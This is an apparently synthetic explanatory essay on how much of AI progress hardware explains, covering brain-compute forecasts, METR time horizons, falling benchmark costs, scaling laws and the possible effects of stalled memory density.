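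Critics disagree about how much credit the method deserves. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected it from the start because he distrusted the anchors and thought a new AI technique could make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that this has not happened so far, and that correcting one or two inputs is enough to produce a reasonable forecast. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* counters that estimating the required computation was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody knows the true requirement, so the dispute remains unsettled, and a forecast of about 2030 could still be wrong even if it agrees with current opinion.

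### What a wrong estimate does to the date

Kurzweil argued that estimates of the brain could be wrong by orders of magnitude without moving the date by many years. Bostrom similarly calculated that a tenfold error would add only three to five years. Both are right for the doubling times they assumed. If the true requirement is E times the estimate, the date moves by

T × log₂ E years.

| Error in the estimate | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 5 years |
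|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 years | 5 years | 17 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 15 years | 50 years |
| 100,000 times | 17 years | 25 years | 83 years |

A thousandfold error shifts the forecast date by about 15 years if capacity doubles every 18 months, and by about 50 years if it doubles every five years. The capacity of a DRAM die now takes five to six years to double. A 15-year shift is tolerable in a long-range forecast, but a 50-year shift makes the forecast nearly useless.

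Published estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by more than a thousandfold. The highest one here is based on Blue Brain, a Swiss project that set out in 2005 to simulate neurons in great detail. Bostrom calculated that simulating the whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second. The next table starts from the fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 and applies the same two doubling times to every estimate.

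| Estimate | Operations per second | Date at 18 months | Date at 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 2007 | 2028 |
| Cotra, brain | 10^15 | 2012 | 2044 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | 2018 | 2066 |
| Bostrom, upper limit | 2.5 × 10^17 | 2024 | 2084 |
| Detailed simulation | 2 × 10^19 | 2033 | 2116 |

If computing capacity doubles every 18 months, the forecast dates span 26 years, and if it doubles every five years, they span 88. The estimates differ mainly because nobody knows how much of what neurons do matters for thinking. Moravec counted the computation an efficient program would need to produce the same result as a group of neurons, while Blue Brain counted the computation needed to simulate the electrical and chemical behaviour of each cell. Building faster computers can't show which approach is right. A forecaster has to choose one before projecting hardware growth, and that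 choice is the most uncertain part of the forecast.

### Where the programs come from

Critics have objected to the third premise, that ability follows hardware, from the beginning, because a fast computer without the right program does nothing intelligent. Brooks, whose iPod example showed how exponential trends end, argues that advances in AI come from ideas, and that no law determines how often those arrive. The forecasters mostly agreed that hardware was not enough. Kurzweil called it "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He expected the programs to come from studying the brain, because brain scanning and brain models were improving exponentially. As AI Impacts points out, he never compared this progress with hardware's or measured it in years, so his argument gives no reason to expect the programs on time.

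The history of chat programs supports Brooks. By 2000 an ordinary computer had the memory Turing had thought necessary, and by 2005 a supercomputer had the speed Moravec had thought necessary, but no program could use either to hold a convincing conversation.

Moravec instead attributed the slow progress before 1990 to weak hardware. Computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI researcher had about 1 MIPS throughout, because budgets fell as fast as computing became cheaper. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines, and chess programs improved steadily for decades. When researchers' computers began to double in power every year after 1990, programs started to read print and recognise speech. This is good evidence that weak hardware had held AI back, but it does not show that strong hardware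 is enough. Chess programs also needed a specific method, searching through possible moves, to turn extra speed into better play.

Learning is a much more general method of that kind. Moravec described how programs that read printed text changed as computers got faster. Programmers built detectors for the parts of letters by hand on computers of about 10 MIPS, but with over 100 MIPS, the programs learned unusual typefaces from examples. He also argued that most of what a brain can do has to come from experience, because the human genome contains only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons.

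At a thousand digits a day each, Turing's sixty programmers would need about 148,000 years to write the 3.2 trillion bits of Llama's parameters by hand. Training sets those values automatically from text, which is close to Turing's proposal to teach a child machine.

Bostrom thought that the knowledge needed to imitate the brain's learning might be available by 2012. He doubted that backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting a neural network after each error, would scale to large networks. But AlexNet, which appeared in 2012, used backpropagation, and so have the large language models since. Researchers had known the method since the 1980s, but it needed far more data and computation than they had at the time. Better hardware turned this old idea into new abilities, which is the strongest reply to Brooks.

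However, it supports only a modified version of the third premise. More hardware does bring more ability when the learning method keeps improving with more computation. But the relevant hardware is what developers use for training, and it need not match the brain in either memory or speed. Moravec foresaw part of this in 1998, when he suggested training robots' programs on factory computers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own and then copying the results. The date then depends on how much ability each extra unit of computation adds, which can't be worked out from estimates of the brain.

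## How much of recent AI progress comes from hardware

Since 2020, AI systems have improved much faster than the chips they run on. Published estimates suggest that about half of the growth in their scores on benchmark tests came from better algorithms, a little over a third from higher spending on computation and about a tenth from cheaper computing. These shares are uncertain, and they understate the role of hardware because researchers need computers to find better algorithms.

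### Measuring ability in hours

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model may work much faster than that.

In METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on two existing sets of tasks, mostly in software, and on 66 new, shorter ones. Models then attempted the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results. In its usual form, the probability of success is

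P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half.

According to METR (2026), the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. That 27-fold growth in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months, which is reasonably close to 3.6 given that the tasks changed.

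The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon of any single model. As of January 2026, METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate, that interval covers 13 months of progress.

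In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in these times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic plot shifts but keeps its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, which could happen if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

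A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This difference cannot explain the recent acceleration, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

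The more serious limitation is the choice of tasks. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. METR's November tests also included work that requires judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

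*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates of AI time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put performance on real work 18 months behind performance on benchmarks. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so performance on real work may be improving more slowly.

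### The falling price of a test score

A second measure is the price of a fixed level of ability. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, which leaves 0.53^4 ≈ 0.079 of the original cost after a year, a fall of about 13-fold.

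In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The price fell about 80-fold a year, far above the average, but prices drop fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that they fall at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, so some of the early decline comes from competition.

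Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the effects of competition, cheaper hardware and better algorithms. They found that the price of achieving a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To limit the effect of competition, they looked only at open models, which any company can run, and then divided out the falling price of hardware. Algorithms accounted for about a threefold gain a year. Estimates vary widely with the test chosen. The paper cites another study in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

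The table sets the two measures of ability beside the hardware trends from earlier sections.

| Quantity | Factor per year | Doubling or halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a given benchmark score | 13 | 3.2 months |
| Time horizon, latest rate | 10 | 3.6 months |
| Computation in leading models' training | 5 | 5.2 months |
| Time horizon, 2019–2025 | 3.3 | 7 months |
| AI computing per dollar, across chip generations | 1.32 | 2.5 years |
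| Flash bit density | 1.26 | 3 years |
| DRAM capacity per die | 1.12–1.15 | 5–6 years |
| SRAM bit density, 2020–2025 | 1.04 | 19 years |

Roodman and Bye say that the cost of AI performance falls six times faster than the cost of computing. They apparently compare continuous growth rates, and TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that their computing-cost series ends in 2001. If we instead use the 32% a year by which AI chips have improved per dollar, the ratio is about nine (ln 13 / ln 1.32). Cheaper computing therefore explains only about 11% of the fall in the cost of reaching a given score, or 16% using Epoch AI's higher estimate of 49% a year.

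### Scaling laws

To divide progress between computation and algorithms, researchers first need to know what extra computation achieves when the algorithm stays the same. Scaling laws describe this. They are formulas fitted to many training runs that predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), estimated

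loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. Their own model had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Of this, 1.69 would remain however large the model and its dataset became. Making both ten times larger takes 100 times as much computation and lowers the loss to 1.81, so it halves the part that training can remove.

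Further gains of the same kind require more and more computation. An algorithm that reaches the same loss with half the computation is equivalent to twice the hardware, so researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much the computation needed for a given result falls each year.

### How Ho and colleagues split the gains

Individual benchmarks are poor for this purpose because models soon reach the top score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They assumed that

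score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year.

The improvement is linear, although METR's time horizons grow exponentially over the same years. The two scales are closely related, and in the conversion Ho and colleagues fitted, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6. Whether ability "grows exponentially" therefore depends partly on the unit used to measure it.

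They then related capability to training computation F:

C = k × ln F + b.

Here k is the gain from more computation and b is the quality of the algorithm. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, models of different sizes shared the same training method, so differences in capability should come from computation alone. The average k was 0.168, so doubling the computation adds 0.12 units of capability. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 through computation alone would have taken about 500 times as much computation.

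Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 times a year.

Taken separately, the three Llama generations imply improvements of 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold a year. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

If training computation grows fivefold a year and computing per dollar grows 1.49-fold, as these estimates and the earlier ones for training budgets suggest, higher spending accounts for the remaining factor of 3.4. Each factor's contribution to capability is k times its logarithm.

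| Source of progress | Units per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 0.30 | 52% |
| Higher spending on training | 0.20 | 36% |
| More computing per dollar | 0.07 | 12% |
| Total | 0.57 | 100% |

The total is close to the measured 0.55 because "better algorithms" means whatever computation doesn't explain, including better training data and any errors in the estimates of computation. Cheaper computing's share ranges from 8% with the lowest of the three values of k to 14% with the highest. With the slower 32% improvement in chips, it is about 8%.

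### Kaplan's statement

Outsiders have to guess how much computation most commercial models used, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives some information from inside Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and first author of an influential 2020 paper on scaling laws, writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best available at the time. xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10^26.

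Kaplan adds that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate every model by the same factor, neither the growth rate nor the split between algorithms and computation changes. If the overestimate has grown over time, algorithms account for a larger share of the progress. For example, if training computation actually grew threefold a year, it would account for 0.18 of the 0.55 units, and algorithms would account for the remaining two-thirds.

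His examples also show that a model can improve a great deal after its initial training on text. Developers follow this stage, called pretraining, with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
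|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best but scored 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. The forecasts of the 1990s were based on the size and speed of the machine, so they could not account for gains of this kind.

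But reinforcement learning takes computation too. When OpenAI introduced o3 in April 2025, it said that it had increased both training computation and reasoning at run time by another order of magnitude. The table therefore shows that pretraining matters less than it used to, but not how much of the rest of the progress came from new methods and how much from more computation.

### Algorithms that need hardware

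Kaplan himself calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with his main claim, because developers use most of their research computing for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments and only a minority to the final training runs of released models. A better algorithm may cut the cost of the next training run sixfold, but researchers may have had to test many others to find it.

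Some improvements are also small until they are used with a lot of computation. Suppose a new method's advantage grows with the square root of the computation used, starting from no advantage at 10^18 operations. It would cut the computation needed by a factor of 10 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 1,000 at 10^24. The exponent is invented, but it shows how a laboratory with small computers could see only a modest improvement from a method that helps much more on large ones.

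In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important innovations from small models one at a time, those innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of ten. They could account for 6,930-fold only by including gains that grow with scale. Most of that came from replacing an older kind of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

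This is strong evidence against treating algorithms and hardware as independent, although it extrapolates from experiments on small models. Ho and colleagues assume that a better algorithm gives the same percentage saving at every scale, and acknowledge that they had too little data to test this. Their estimate implies that with constant training computation, capability would still grow by 0.3 units a year, which would triple the time horizon. That is probably too optimistic if computing stops growing altogether, because researchers would also be limited to a fixed number of chips.

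Unlike Kaplan, Epoch AI argues in *AI in 2030* that "compute scaling is the key to AI progress" and treats algorithms and data as important but secondary. They disagree less than this suggests, because Kaplan is explaining what made recent models better, while Epoch AI is explaining what developers need to keep improving them. Both can be right if more computing power leads to more discoveries.

AI systems now do some of the research themselves, which ties AI progress more closely to hardware. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably comes from AI help. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.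 If the estimate is right, some of the research work now depends on AI chips and memory.

### Brooks's objection after nine years

Brooks argued in 2017 that no physical process drives AI the way shrinking transistors drove Moore's law. Chip designers knew that a smaller transistor would still work and roughly what they would gain from it, whereas AI researchers had to wait for new ideas.

Scaling laws refute part of this argument. They let a developer forecast the loss of a large model from much smaller ones before training it. Time horizons have also grown regularly enough to forecast. Cotra explains that extending the 2019 to 2025 trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of 2026. In January her median forecast was 24 hours because progress seemed to be speeding up, but by March she considered this much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast,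 though METR measured it on different tasks.

The rest of Brooks's argument holds up better. A scaling law predicts what a given amount of computation will achieve, but not whether anyone will pay for it. The rate of progress has also changed when a new idea arrived. Ho and colleagues find that capability grew by 0.35 units a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. They connect the change with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their method detected accelerations that weren't there in 38% of simulations, but METR's data show a similar change. A forecaster who trusted the old trend in September 2024 would have underestimated progress over the following year.

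However, Brooks overstates the contrast with chips. Engineers could predict from physics what a smaller transistor would do, but not when someone would manage to make it. The timing depended on how much research the industry could pay for, and the same is true of AI.

### If memory density stopped growing

If DRAM density stopped increasing, the main effects on AI would be on the cost of running models, their size and the length of text they can handle. The direct effect on cost would be small compared with the current rate of progress. DRAM prices fell by 12 to 15% a year after 2010. If memory made up the whole cost of running a model and its price stopped falling, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score would fall about 11-fold a year instead of 13-fold.

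During the shortage of 2025 and 2026, the price of DDR5 rose 4.6-fold, enough to cancel 9 to 12 years of such declines, yet the lowest price of reaching a given score kept falling. This evidence is limited because many AI companies were still using chips they had bought before the shortage or had fixed prices by contract, so the full effect on AI prices may come later.

Model size is more exposed to a slowdown in memory density. Denser dies supplied only 1.6 of the 4.2 doublings in memory per AI processor between 2017 and 2026, but the other sources of growth are running out, since stacks may not grow much beyond 20 dies. Developers could still spread a larger model over more processors. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs three of NVIDIA's Rubin processors, and a model ten times its size would need 24. The larger model would be expensive to run, and the links between processors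 would slow it down.

Progress does not always require larger models. Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a home graphics card are a year or less behind the best models of any size. Such cards have at most 32 gigabytes of memory, so what a model can do in a fixed amount of memory has been rising quickly. Part of this progress depends on large models, because developers often train small ones on their output. Fixed memory would limit a model's knowledge of facts more than its reasoning, because each parameter can store only a few bits, although a model can look up facts in cheaper storage.

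The halt would probably affect long inputs first, because their key-value caches take up so much memory. With a cache like Llama 3 70B's, the 188 gigabytes left over in the earlier example hold about 570,000 tokens across all users. AI agents that work for days on one task need long contexts, so their cost per user would stay high.

Better algorithms can also do much to offset slow growth in memory capacity. DeepSeek's compression made the cache about ten times smaller. The capacity of DRAM dies has recently grown by 12 to 15% a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take 16 to 20 years. But developers cannot keep compressing the cache indefinitely without discarding information that the model needs.

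If memory density stopped growing, the largest effect on AI progress might be indirect, through the supply of chips. Every extra gigabyte would need more silicon, and the largest buyers already use nearly all the world's HBM. Memory makers would have to build factories faster to supply the same growth in AI processors. If they fell behind, developers would have fewer chips for training and experiments, and algorithmic progress would slow too.
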